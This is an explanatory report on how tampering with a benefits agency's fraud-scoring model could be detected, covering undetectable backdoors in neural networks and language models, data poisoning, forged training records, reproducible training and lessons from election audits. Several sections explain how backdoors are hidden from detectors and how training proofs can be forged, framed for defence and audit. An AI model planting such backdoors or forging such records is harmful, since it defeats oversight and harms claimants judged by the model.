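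Stored claims help here too, because some may already contain valid signatures from accomplices. Changing one character of a signed claim normally makes its signature invalid, so the model gives the score it would have given without the backdoor. An investigator could make slightly altered copies of all 100,000 claims, run them through a copy of the model and look for scores that jump, which is far easier than guessing a signature. The scores of some honest claims would also jump, for example if the income was right at a cut-off, and a more elaborate backdoor could still work after small changes.

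### A pattern in the random numbers

The white-box construction uses a simple network whose first layer has random weights that never change. Each unit in that layer computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the input. Training determines only how to combine the cosines into a decision.

The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The tampered numbers still look random but contain a faint pattern along a secret direction. Someone who knows the direction can shift any input along it so that all the cosines the model computes change sign, which reverses the decision.

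The proof shows that any feasible test for this pattern could also solve certain lattice problems, which involve finding short distances in a grid with many dimensions. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on these problems being hard. A similar construction for another simple network assumes that finding a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network is infeasible.

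Most of the earlier checks would miss this backdoor. Traceback would find no poisoned examples, and the file's hash would match the approved one. The vendor could even give the agency a valid proof that it had run the right program on the right data, unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

The result has limits. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the pattern would survive if developers trained every layer of the network, as they usually do. The same shift works on every input, so anyone who obtains both the original and altered versions of a claim can subtract one from the other to get the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that people without the key can manipulate the model at least as effectively by other means, so the key gives its owner no special power even though the pattern is still undetectable.

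### Larger models and unlimited computing power

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to image models that people download ready-made. Such a model is a single set of weights, with no natural range of clean models to compare it with, so the researchers created a range by adding random noise to the clean weights. They proved that, under a standard assumption, no feasible test can distinguish the backdoored model from these noisy clean ones.

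The experiments covered the attack on nine combinations of model and image collection. On one standard collection, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where guessing gives 0. The backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals.

The proof doesn't cover an investigator who has the original model. If the agency can download the same public model again, it can see at once that someone changed the weights. The vendor would then have to explain why it added noise that made the model worse.

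*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models by scrambling the program inside the network so that nobody can work out what it does. Choudhary and colleagues think this kind of scrambling is still impractical.

Bogdanov and colleagues removed the limit on the investigator's computing power. They measure the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest difference any test could achieve between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags honest ones. If the distance is 0.1 and half the models have a backdoor, even a perfect investigator can classify at most 55% of them correctly. The distance shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more strongly.

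Their backdoor is a secret change that can be added to any input and barely affects the output. A fraudster might use it to turn a harmless claim into a very different one with almost the same low score. The researchers tested the idea on pictures of ankle boots, so it is unclear whether the altered claim would look plausible to a caseworker. The proof requires a fixed, random first layer, limits on how strongly the later layers stretch or shrink differences, and whole-number inputs.

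With unlimited computing power, an investigator could find such a change by trying every possible change. But honestly trained models of this kind contain similar changes that nobody planted, so finding one wouldn't prove tampering. Finding the secret change on a vendor's laptop would be much stronger evidence of tampering, because nobody could feasibly have computed it from the finished model. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that honest developers could use such a secret to prove that they trained a model.

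### What poisoned data can't hide

As Khilar observes, these proofs all assume that the attacker constructs the weights. An insider who can only add training examples has much less control.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker can't get the same protection by putting false labels on training data. Suppose an insider has a secret rule for which claims to exempt, and trains the model on claims labelled by that rule. If the model applies the rule correctly to new claims, the training program has learned the rule from examples. An investigator with as many correctly labelled examples could run the same program and learn it too. If the rule is too complicated to learn from examples, the insider can't install it this way.

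Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One rule checked whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. The other multiplied each number by a secret factor, added the results, divided the sum by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. The attacker and the defender each trained a model on the same number of examples.

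| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights for all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

For the harder rule, both sides did no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule behind them.

An investigator may not have enough examples. If a confession identifies the accomplices' claims, the agency might have 50 with the trigger after one month and 600 after a year. Without a confession, it would have to find inputs that set off the backdoor. In another of Kaneko's experiments, an existing trigger inversion method supplied good enough examples when the trigger combined up to eight phrases, but most attempts failed with ten. The theorem concerns only reconstructing the rule, so it doesn't guarantee that an investigator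 can tell a poisoned model from a clean one. It also doesn't cover poisoned examples that the attacker designs around a secret key.

Some results favour the defender even when the attacker chooses the whole model. Kaneko describes work by Paul Christiano and colleagues on a game in which the attacker picks a function with a backdoor and the defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. The defender can win if the function belongs to a class that is easy to learn from examples, or if it is a decision tree, the case that Khilar cites. But under a strong cryptographic assumption, the attacker wins if the function can be any program of reasonable size. According to *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on this research, the attacker's strategy depends on a secret key. A defender who could see how the model was built might therefore avoid the problem, which is another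 reason for an agency to keep its training records.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An agency could remove a backdoor without detecting it, according to *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there were none.

A simple example is a program that adds two numbers and keeps only the last two digits of the result, but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To find 7 + 5 safely, the user picks a random number, say 31, and asks for 7 + 31 and 5 − 31. The program answers 38 and 74, because −26 wraps round to 74. The user then asks for 38 + 74 and gets 12. Each attempt takes three calls, so at most about 45% of attempts go wrong. If the user repeats the process with many random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right.

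A similar method works for a fraud score that should be close to a weighted sum of the facts in a claim. The agency runs the model on random claims that look ordinary and calculates the suspicious claim's score from the results, instead of relying on the model's own score for that claim. The random claims are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The agency needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it could do this with a model on a vendor's computers.

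The method works only if the true pattern of fraud is simple enough. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it works for patterns close to weighted sums, polynomials and some other functions, including shallow decision trees. They make no assumptions about the suspect model, which could have been tampered with in any way.

An older approach adds random noise to several copies of the suspicious claim and averages the model's scores for them. It can fail because an attacker who expects it can also corrupt the scores for all the nearby claims.

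Cleaning protects future claims but doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the model. An investigator could compare the cleaned model's scores with the stored ones and examine the claims whose scores differ most. Some differences would not be caused by tampering, because the cleaned model is only an approximation.

### The unexplained seeds

If a backdoor can hide in random numbers, an investigator needs to know where those numbers came from. A dispute about US cryptography standards shows how hard it can be to find this out later.

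In 2000, NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that many websites now use for digital signatures. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds for the curves without explaining where they came from. When the cryptographer Valsorda offered a reward for the seeds' origin in 2023, he noted that the standard described the curves as generated "verifiably at random". Anyone could hash a seed and confirm that it produced the published curve. But if the NSA had secretly known how to break one curve in a billion, it could have tried about a billion seeds and supplied one that produced a weak curve and still passed this check.

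People had some reason to suspect the NIST curves, because the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. The usual story was that an NSA employee had made the curves' seeds by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the exact words. In 2019, NIST answered a freedom-of-information request by saying it had no relevant documents, according to correspondence in MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*.

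In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of the company's AI model, Claude, without mentioning the joke. Claude found the answer in under 30 minutes, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026). The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. For the widely used P-256 curve, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and the generator's 1,842nd candidate became the seed.

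Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports that he reproduced the result with his own program. He also calculated how much choice the NSA could have had. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and 16 candidates per second makes about a billion possibilities, or 30 bits. The attack that critics had feared needed 70 bits, about a trillion times as many possibilities. About half of the valid candidates never appeared in the standard, and nobody knows why.

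Most specialists had trusted the curves despite the speculation, but Valsorda thinks it damaged confidence in sound cryptography. An unexplained seed is therefore weak evidence of tampering, though it can leave an agency under suspicion for decades.

For outsourced training, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the customer could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that it had drawn them properly, or several servers could generate them together, so that one honest server would be enough. The benefits agency could also avoid the question by publishing the seed's origin in advance:

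1. The agency publishes hashes of the training data and program, and names the random number generator.
2. It announces how it will compute the seed from a future public event, such as the winning numbers of three national lotteries on a certain date. (After Tipton, one lottery might not be enough.)
3. After the draws, anyone can compute the seed, and the vendor must train the model with it.

The order matters because a vendor that could choose from 1,000 past dates would have 1,000 seeds to try. A vendor that could abandon a training run and wait for next week's draw could also try more than one seed, so the agency should require it to report every run.

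The vendor might still ignore the seed and use its own numbers. In a network whose first layer does not change during training, an investigator can regenerate that layer from the seed and compare it with the model's weights in seconds. In most other networks, training changes all the weights, so the investigator would have to repeat the training.

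## Can training be repeated to check the result?

An investigator who has the training data, code, settings and random seed can train the model again and compare the new file's hash with that of the suspect file. If the hashes match, the records correctly describe how the model was trained. The check would catch a data scientist who signed a clean dataset but trained on a different one, or a vendor who ignored the agreed seed and hid a backdoor in the random numbers.

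Programmers already do something similar with ordinary software. A compiler turns the source code people write into the file a computer runs. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file, so outsiders can confirm that a published program matches its source. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) applies this idea to AI models and calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem". But much of its evidence comes from running models, which is easier to repeat than training them.

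### Why honest runs differ

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round the result of each addition. Suppose a computer kept only three digits and had to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. In a common 32-bit format, adding them in that order gives about 0.200000003. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 first, then −0.1, gives about 0.200000018.

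Training consists of a vast number of such sums, and their order depends on the hardware. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of processor split it differently. Some software libraries also time several ways of doing a calculation before they start and choose the fastest, which may not be the same one next time. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that the same seed produces different sequences of random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor and an Apple graphics processor.

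These differences grow as training continues. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, trained an image-recognition model twice from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. After one training step, the distance between the two models was about 0.1% of the distance between models trained independently from different starting weights. By the end of training, it was about 96%. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), rounding differences between runs with the same seed could determine whether training stalled.

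Many libraries have a deterministic mode, which makes the computer do its calculations in a fixed order. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that this mode made repeated training steps match exactly on the same type of graphics processor, but not on a different type. An agency that wants to repeat its training years later therefore needs the old software versions and the same type of hardware.

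Deterministic training can also be slower. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic training can cut the speed of attention, a central calculation in language models, by up to 37.9%. The paper presents a faster method and describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry.

### Retraining a small model

If the benefits agency's fraud model is a set of decision trees, retraining it on 100,000 past claims may take only minutes on an ordinary computer. On the same machine with the same software, the retrained model will often be identical to the original. To get an identical model on other machines too, the agency could use a version of XGBoost that Melissaris and colleagues built for their cryptographic proofs. This version calculates in whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order, and its accuracy was within one percentage point of the standard program's.

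The agency should find out whether its training is repeatable before anyone suspects tampering. On the day it approves a model, it could train the model twice and compare the hashes. If they match, a mismatch two years later is worth investigating. If they don't, the agency can train 20 versions and run them on the same claims to measure how much the results of untampered versions differ. The results should differ mostly on claims close to the cut-off score. If all 20 versions score 50 claims far above the cut-off and the installed model clears all 50, rounding is a very unlikely explanation.

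Retraining can also test a suspicion about particular data. Suppose traceback has identified 50 suspect training claims with the odd employer spelling. The investigator could train one version without those claims and several others, each without 50 randomly chosen claims. If only the first version flags the accomplices' claims as fraud, the 50 suspect claims very probably caused the exemption.

### What a match or mismatch means

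A matching rerun shows that the recorded data, code, settings and seed produce the installed model, but any of these may be poisoned. If the insider planted false claims in the training data before approval, training on the same data will reproduce the backdoor. The match still narrows the search, because it rules out a swapped file and hidden training data. Any poison must be in the recorded materials, which the investigator now has.

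A mismatch shows only that something is different. The agency may have updated a library, replaced a computer or deleted some claimants' records to protect their privacy. The investigator can test these explanations one at a time. If restoring 12 deleted records makes the hashes match, the deletion explains the whole difference. If nothing makes them match, someone may have tampered with the model, or the agency may have kept poor records.

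### Replaying a language model

An agency can't retrain a large language model, because it has neither the vendor's data nor enough computers. Exact repetition takes a lot of work even for a small model such as Gensyn's OPEN-1B, which has 1.6 billion weights. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum and calculated each random number directly from the seed and that number's position in the sequence, so that any step of the training gives identical results on several kinds of processor. They published the data, the code, a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a checkpoint for every hundredth step.

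Training OPEN-1B took 29.5 days on 48 data-centre processors. Reproducible training was about five times slower than training with standard software on the same machines. Partly for this reason, the team used a tenth as much text as the developers of a similar open model, and OPEN-1B did worse than that model on most tests.

An auditor loads a checkpoint, repeats the training from there and compares the hashes. At the speed the team measured on a machine with eight of the processors, a single one would need about a day to replay the 100 steps between two checkpoints, and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run. If someone had secretly added data in one of the roughly 810 stretches between checkpoints, an auditor who replayed 81 at random would have a 10% chance of finding it. The team therefore wants many volunteers to check different parts. They would all depend to some extent on Gensyn,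 whose proprietary library makes the arithmetic reproducible.

Repeating only the fine-tuning is more realistic for an agency that adapted a public model itself. The agency would need its fine-tuning records and the exact starting model, which it can identify by its hash.

### Finding the first step that differs

Srivastava and colleagues used a different method to obtain identical models on three types of NVIDIA graphics processor. They did each calculation with extra precision and then rounded the result, which usually removes the small differences between machines. But if a result lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded values, one machine may round up and another down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in these cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. The method worked for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million, both in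 full training and in fine-tuning.

When two runs can match exactly, the investigator can also find where they first differ. The trainer and the auditor each store the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the top hashes differ, they compare hashes further down, each time halving the part of the run that could contain the first difference. With 1,024 checkpoints, about ten comparisons are enough to find the first checkpoint that differs. A neutral expert then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

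This shows the investigator which batch of data and which settings to examine. It also protects an honest trainer, because an auditor can't just declare the model wrong. But the trainer has to cooperate, and Srivastava and colleagues would treat a refusal to provide the hashes as a failed audit.

### Checking samples with a tolerance

If exact repetition isn't possible, an investigator can repeat short stretches of training and accept small differences. This is the basis of Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues designed mainly to help the owner of a stolen model prove that they had trained it. It works like this:

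1. During training, the trainer regularly saves checkpoints and records which examples the model used in each step, along with hashes of those examples.
2. A verifier examines the starting weights. They must look random or come from a model with its own proof, because a cheat could otherwise present a finished model as the starting point.
3. In each pass through the data, the verifier picks the stretches where the weights changed most, loads the checkpoint at the start of each one and repeats the training up to the next.
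4. The verifier accepts a stretch if ‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ, where W′ is the verifier's result, W is the trainer's checkpoint and δ is the largest distance that honest rounding could explain.

The verifier concentrates on the largest changes because honest training usually moves in small steps, while a forger who takes shortcuts is likely to leave a large jump. In the experiments, saving one checkpoint per pass through the data, as many developers already do, was enough to keep the differences from repeating honest training well below the distance between unrelated models.

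Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computing as training the model, but other researchers then found ways to do it with less. A forger can choose starting weights that look random but are already close to the finished model. A forger can also design or reorder the training examples so that they push the weights in a chosen direction, or join the beginning of one training run to the end of another. The tolerance and the limited number of checks allow these methods to work.

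### Committing to the data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) responded with a stricter scheme called Proof-of-Training-Data. It is meant to work even against a cheat who is willing to use more computing power than honest training would take, as an insider with a backdoor to hide might well be.

The trainer first has to commit to the data by computing the seed from it:

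seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r),

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples and r is a number that the trainer chooses, so that it can run more than one experiment. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single character in one example changes everything, so a forger can no longer design examples to suit the weights at a particular point in the training.

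Next, the verifier tests whether the model remembers the data it supposedly just saw. For an example d, the memory score is

M(d) = (average error on examples kept out of training) − (error on d).

The score is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, and gradually falls after that. If someone invented a checkpoint, this peak is missing. If someone joined two runs together, the later checkpoints show no sign of memorization of the data from before the join. In experiments on language models, Choi and colleagues could detect these signs by testing 1% of the examples, which took about 1.3% of the computation used for the original training.

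The verifier can't run the memory test on data that the trainer never disclosed. Repeating a stretch of training can reveal such data. When the researchers secretly added 5% of text from another source to one stretch, the weights changed by a suspicious amount. But they acknowledge that the scheme misses small additions and so can't detect an inserted backdoor. The scheme also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a type of training in which the data isn't known in advance.

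### Forged batches

Data forging is an attempt to falsify the record of a real training run. The forger keeps the checkpoints but replaces some of the recorded examples with others that would have changed the weights by almost the same amount. A vendor could then claim that its model was never trained on certain private files. An insider could use the same method to remove planted claims from the training record.

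Earlier researchers had argued that such forgeries would pass as rounding error. Suliman and colleagues measured the rounding errors in honest training, using four models with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights. The smallest model predicted outcomes from a table of facts about people, as a fraud model does. They then compared these errors with the error left when a forger replaced every example in a batch (the group of examples used in one training step). The forger's error was at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest-training error in two of the three number formats, and about 100 times larger in the least precise format.

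A forger who replaces only one example in a batch does better. In the least precise format, with batches of 100, some of these forgeries produced errors no larger than honest ones. But a forger has to replace the example every time it appears in training, and the error varied widely from one point to another. Single replacements matter most for an insider with 50 planted claims among 100,000, since most batches would contain none or only one.

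Choosing the tolerance is also hard. For one small image model, honest errors were around 10⁻⁸ when the verifier used the same type of graphics processor as the trainer, and up to 10⁻⁶ with a different type. A verifier who set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ without knowing which processor the trainer had used could reject an honest record. Suliman and colleagues conclude that a verifier who measures honest errors carefully can catch the existing attacks, though better attacks may follow.

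### Cryptographic proofs of training

A trainer who won't reveal the data could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof that the training followed the agreed program, which the verifier can check without repeating the training. But the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that a proof of training is much harder to produce than a proof of one decision, because training takes a long time, often involves randomness and requires far more computation.

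The credit-card test by Melissaris and colleagues showed that this is already possible for XGBoost models. Across their three datasets, a proof for 100 trees took 19 to 53 minutes over a fast network. The time rose in proportion to the number of trees but depended much less on the number of records.

Training is harder to prove for neural networks. *zkDL* (2023) proved one training step of a network with 10 million weights in less than a second. A later system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes per step for an image-recognition network called VGG-11, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), or 22 minutes, according to Srivastava and colleagues. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by proving only the training of a small add-on to a language model.

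| System | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Melissaris and colleagues | Complete training of an XGBoost model with 100 trees | 19–53 minutes |
| *zkDL* | One training step, 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One training step of VGG-11 | 15–22 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step of training an add-on | 17–31 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on chosen text, 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds |
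| Liang and colleagues | The same, 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

The systems use different networks and hardware, so their proving times aren't directly comparable. The total time also depends on the number of training steps. The image model in the Proof-of-Learning experiments trained for 78,000 steps, so proving the whole run would take a little under 22 hours at one second per step, or more than two years at 15 minutes per step.

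The fast results for large models come from proving how well the finished model performs, not how it was trained. Liang and colleagues take this approach because they consider a proof of every training step to require too much computation to be practical for large language models. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit the test. The trainer then proves the model's score on that text. The times cover the main calculations rather than a complete proof.

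A vendor could use this method to prove its test results without handing over the model. But the proof doesn't show which data the vendor used, and it can miss a backdoor just as any other performance test can.

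## What do election audits teach?

Hashing a model's files, scanning its weights and repeating its training are all ways to check the software. Election auditors can instead check whether the result is right, whatever the software did, by comparing the machines' count with paper ballots.

### Software independence

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, call a voting system software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The definition covers both mistakes and tampering, so an auditor can find a wrong result without knowing which caused it.

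A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test, because a recount can only add up the same numbers its software recorded. A scanner that reads paper ballots passes, because people can count the paper by hand. If the law also accepts the paper as the official record, officials can correct a wrong result without holding a new election. Rivest and Wack call this property strong software independence.

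Rivest and Wack doubt that testing voting machines can replace paper records of votes. One voting system was supposed to hold 10,000 votes but held only 3,000. It lost 4,400 people's votes, and officials had to repeat part of the election. Rivest and Wack think running test votes through the machines on election day would probably have missed this fault. Checking that a machine runs the certified software also wouldn't catch an error in the certified version.

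The paper record protects voters only if the software can't alter it and the voters check it. A blind voter who relies on software to read the ballot aloud has less protection. Rivest and Wack also advise against using a second electronic record from another vendor in place of paper, because voters would still need software to check both records.

### Sixty-two ballots

Counting every ballot by hand takes a lot of work. A risk-limiting audit counts a random sample and continues to a full hand count unless the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner really won. The most efficient kind, a ballot-comparison audit, works like this:

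1. Officials work out how many ballots there are and where to find them, without relying on the voting machines.
2. The voting system provides a record of how it read each ballot, with a way to find the matching piece of paper.
3. Officials choose a risk limit, such as 5%.
4. They draw ballots at random, read each one and compare it with the machine's record.
5. They stop if the evidence meets the risk limit. Otherwise, they draw more ballots, and if necessary they count them all.

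Suppose the machines report 5,500 votes for one candidate and 4,500 for the other, a margin of 10%. If the loser really tied or won, the machines must have overstated the margin by at least 1,000 votes. Misreading one ballot can add at most two votes to the margin, by turning a vote for the loser into one for the winner, so at least 500 of the 10,000 ballots, or 5%, must have been misread. The chance that 59 random draws would miss all of them is less than 5%.

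Glazer, Spertus and Stark (2020), in *More style, less work*, use a formula of Stark's that adds a small safety allowance. With no discrepancies, the sample size is

n = 2γ ln(1/α) / μ = 2 × 1.03905 × 2.996 / 0.1 ≈ 62,

where α is the risk limit, μ is the margin as a share of all ballots and γ is the allowance. The number of ballots cast doesn't appear in the formula, so 62 ballots would also be enough in an election with ten million voters and the same percentage margin. The formula is a slight approximation, and the exact stopping rule in *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* gives 61.

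Discrepancies make the audit longer. Under the exact rule, the audit needs about 13 extra ballots if the machine recorded one ballot as blank but the paper shows a vote for the loser, and about 67 extra if the machine recorded a vote for the winner instead. The allowance γ prevents one such ballot from automatically forcing a full count.

Close elections also need larger samples. At a margin of 1%, the formula gives about 620 ballots. If the voting system can't match its records to individual ballots, officials can instead check whether the sampled ballots support the reported winner. The sample for this kind of audit grows much faster as the margin shrinks, roughly quadrupling each time the margin halves.

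A 5% risk limit means that, if the reported winner did not really win, the audit has at most a 5% chance of failing to correct the result. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the reported winner won, or that the machines read every ballot correctly. The guarantee holds only if nobody has replaced or altered the paper ballots.

Even the number of ballots has to come from outside the voting system. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, point out that an error in this count about as large as the margin can invalidate the audit's guarantee. By their estimates, counting the ballots in each batch takes 95% to 99% of the audit time in large states at moderate margins. They propose weighing or measuring the stacks for a rough count, then counting randomly selected batches by hand to check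 the machines' more precise figures.

### Looking for odd patterns

Outsiders who can't see the ballots sometimes have only the published totals. They can use statistical election forensics to search these for patterns that fraud might leave, such as too many totals ending in the same digit, a cluster of polling stations with nearly 100% turnout, or turnout that rises with one party's share of the vote.

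Suppose a polling station has 1,000 registered voters, of whom 600 vote, 300 for party A and 300 for party B. If someone adds 200 false ballots for party A, turnout rises from 60% to 80% and A's share rises from 50% to 62.5%. Fraud of this kind at many stations would make turnout and A's share rise together.

*Statistical detection of systematic election irregularities* (Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues, 2012) presents a leading method. It plots every polling station by turnout and the winner's share of the vote, then estimates how much ballot stuffing would best explain the shape of the plot. In most of the countries studied, the stations formed compact clusters, but in Russia and Uganda the clusters stretched towards 100% turnout and 100% support for the winner, as they would under large-scale ballot stuffing.

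But honest elections can produce unusual patterns too. Party A could have produced the same figures at the station above by driving 200 of its supporters to the polls. Canada's results form two clusters because people in Quebec vote differently from the rest of the country. Tests based on digits have an even weaker record. Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011) tried one based on Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit should appear, on simulated and real elections. They found it about as reliable as a coin toss.

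These methods can help investigators decide where to look, but an odd pattern can have causes other than fraud, just as a sudden change in an agency's decisions can. A risk-limiting audit avoids this problem because it compares the result with the ballots themselves instead of with a theory of how people vote.

### Antrim County

Early on November 4, 2020, Antrim County, Michigan, published results that gave Joe Biden 7,769 votes and Donald Trump 4,509. The final figures were 5,960 for Biden and 9,748 for Trump. Trump's supporters treated the reversal as evidence of fraud.

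Michigan officials asked the computer scientist J. Alex Halderman to investigate. In *The Antrim County 2020 Election Incident*, Halderman (2022) traced the error to a late ballot correction that added a blank line for a write-in candidate, which shifted the internal number of every later choice by one. Staff updated the county's central computer but only two of the 18 scanners. When the computer loaded results from most of the other scanners, it read votes for Trump as votes for Biden and ignored most of the votes for Biden.

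A private firm, Allied Security Operations Group, had examined the same equipment and concluded that the manufacturer had deliberately designed it to create fraud. The 68% error rate it reported was the share of lines in one scanner's log that it had classed as errors, not the share of ballots. Many of those lines recorded harmless events, such as the scanner returning a badly fed ballot. The firm also claimed that someone must have deleted the log of manual changes to votes, but the county had never bought the feature that produces that log.

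Halderman tested his explanation by using the mismatched settings to count the data from the scanners' memory cards. This reproduced the wrong presidential results from every affected scanner, while using the correct settings gave the final results.

The county's computer had serious security weaknesses. Staff shared an account with full control, including the power to alter logs and databases, so nobody could rule out tampering from the computer's records alone. But the county also had the paper ballots, and in December 2020 officials counted the presidential votes by hand. They found one fewer vote for Biden and 12 more for Trump. According to the State of Michigan, Republican and Democratic officials took part in the count. The hand count confirmed who had won the county without relying on the computer, and Halderman's reconstruction explained why the first totals were wrong. The fraud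 claims continued to circulate anyway.

### Venezuela's tally sheets

On July 29, 2024, Venezuela's electoral council announced that President Nicolás Maduro had won re-election with 51.2% of the vote, against 44.2% for Edmundo González. It refused to publish results for individual polling stations and blamed a cyberattack without giving evidence.

The voting machines also printed a tally sheet at each polling station. The parties' poll watchers were legally entitled to official copies, according to The Carter Center's *Center Finds Democracy Thwarted in Venezuela*. The opposition collected thousands of these copies on election night and published them online.

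The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) compares the sheets with the announced result. The sheets covered 24,532 of the 30,026 polling stations, or 81.7%, and showed 7,156,462 votes for González and 3,241,461 for Maduro. The remaining stations had 3,576,544 registered voters. Even if all of them had voted for Maduro, he would have had 6,818,005 votes and González would still have won.

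The electoral council's second announcement conflicts even more clearly with the opposition's copies. It covered 96.87% of the tally sheets and gave González 5,326,104 votes, according to *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents Venezuela 2024* (2024) by MOE, a Colombian election observation group. The opposition's copies show about 1.8 million more votes for him from fewer stations, so either the copies or the announced totals must be false.

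The Venezuelan government alleged a massive forgery. The Carter Center judged this implausible, because the original sheets its team examined were on the council's security paper and had hashes, digital signatures, and the signatures of polling staff and party representatives. The online images showed the same features, and their varied quality suggested that thousands of people had photographed the sheets with their own phones. The team also checked the opposition's typed figures against the images for 100 random polling stations and found no differences. A separate Associated Press analysis, *Vote tallies provided by Venezuela opposition casts doubt on official election results* (Garcia Cano, Goodman and Kastanis, 2024), also indicated that González had won significantly more votes than the council had announced. Neither the council nor Maduro's party produced its own copies of the sheets.

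The first announcement also contained a suspicious numerical pattern. It gave Maduro 5,150,092 votes, González 4,445,978 and the other candidates 462,704, a total of 10,058,774. Exactly 51.2%, 44.2% and 4.6% of that total, rounded to whole votes, are the same three numbers. About 10,000 vote counts round to any given tenth of a percent, so the chance that both leading candidates would get the count closest to the exact percentage is about one in 100 million. Someone almost certainly calculated the vote counts from the percentages. But a clerk who had received only a total and rounded percentages could have done this innocently, so the pattern is much weaker evidence of a false result than the tally sheets.

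The tally sheets don't make the system software-independent, because the voting machines printed them. They show that the announced result did not match the machines' totals, but not whether the machines counted correctly. But the machines also printed a paper receipt for each vote, and after the polls closed, people at more than half of the polling stations publicly counted these receipts. The electoral council cancelled a later audit that would have compared the receipts with the machines' memory, the tally sheets and the central computer's figures.

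On August 22, Venezuela's Supreme Court confirmed Maduro's victory after a review that excluded opposition representatives and had no published method. Strong evidence was not enough to change the official result. (Kenya's Supreme Court, by contrast, annulled a presidential election in 2017.)

### What could replace the ballot

Benefits decisions have no independent record equivalent to a paper ballot. An agency could create one in several ways, but each would cover only part of the process.

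| Independent record | Tampering it could expose | Tampering it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents, such as an employer's tax filing | Someone falsified the claimant's income before scoring | Someone cancelled a flag, leaving the income correct |
| A copy of the claim and decision that the applicant keeps | Someone later changed the record to the applicant's disadvantage | Someone changed it to help an accomplice |
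| A fresh decision by an independent official | Someone altered the data, the model or the result | Someone altered a claim outside the sample |

The applicant's copy is the closest equivalent to a ballot. It should list the facts the agency recorded and carry the agency's digital signature, so that neither side can alter it unnoticed. But the applicant has to read it and report any errors. An applicant who can't understand the copy is in a similar position to the blind voter.

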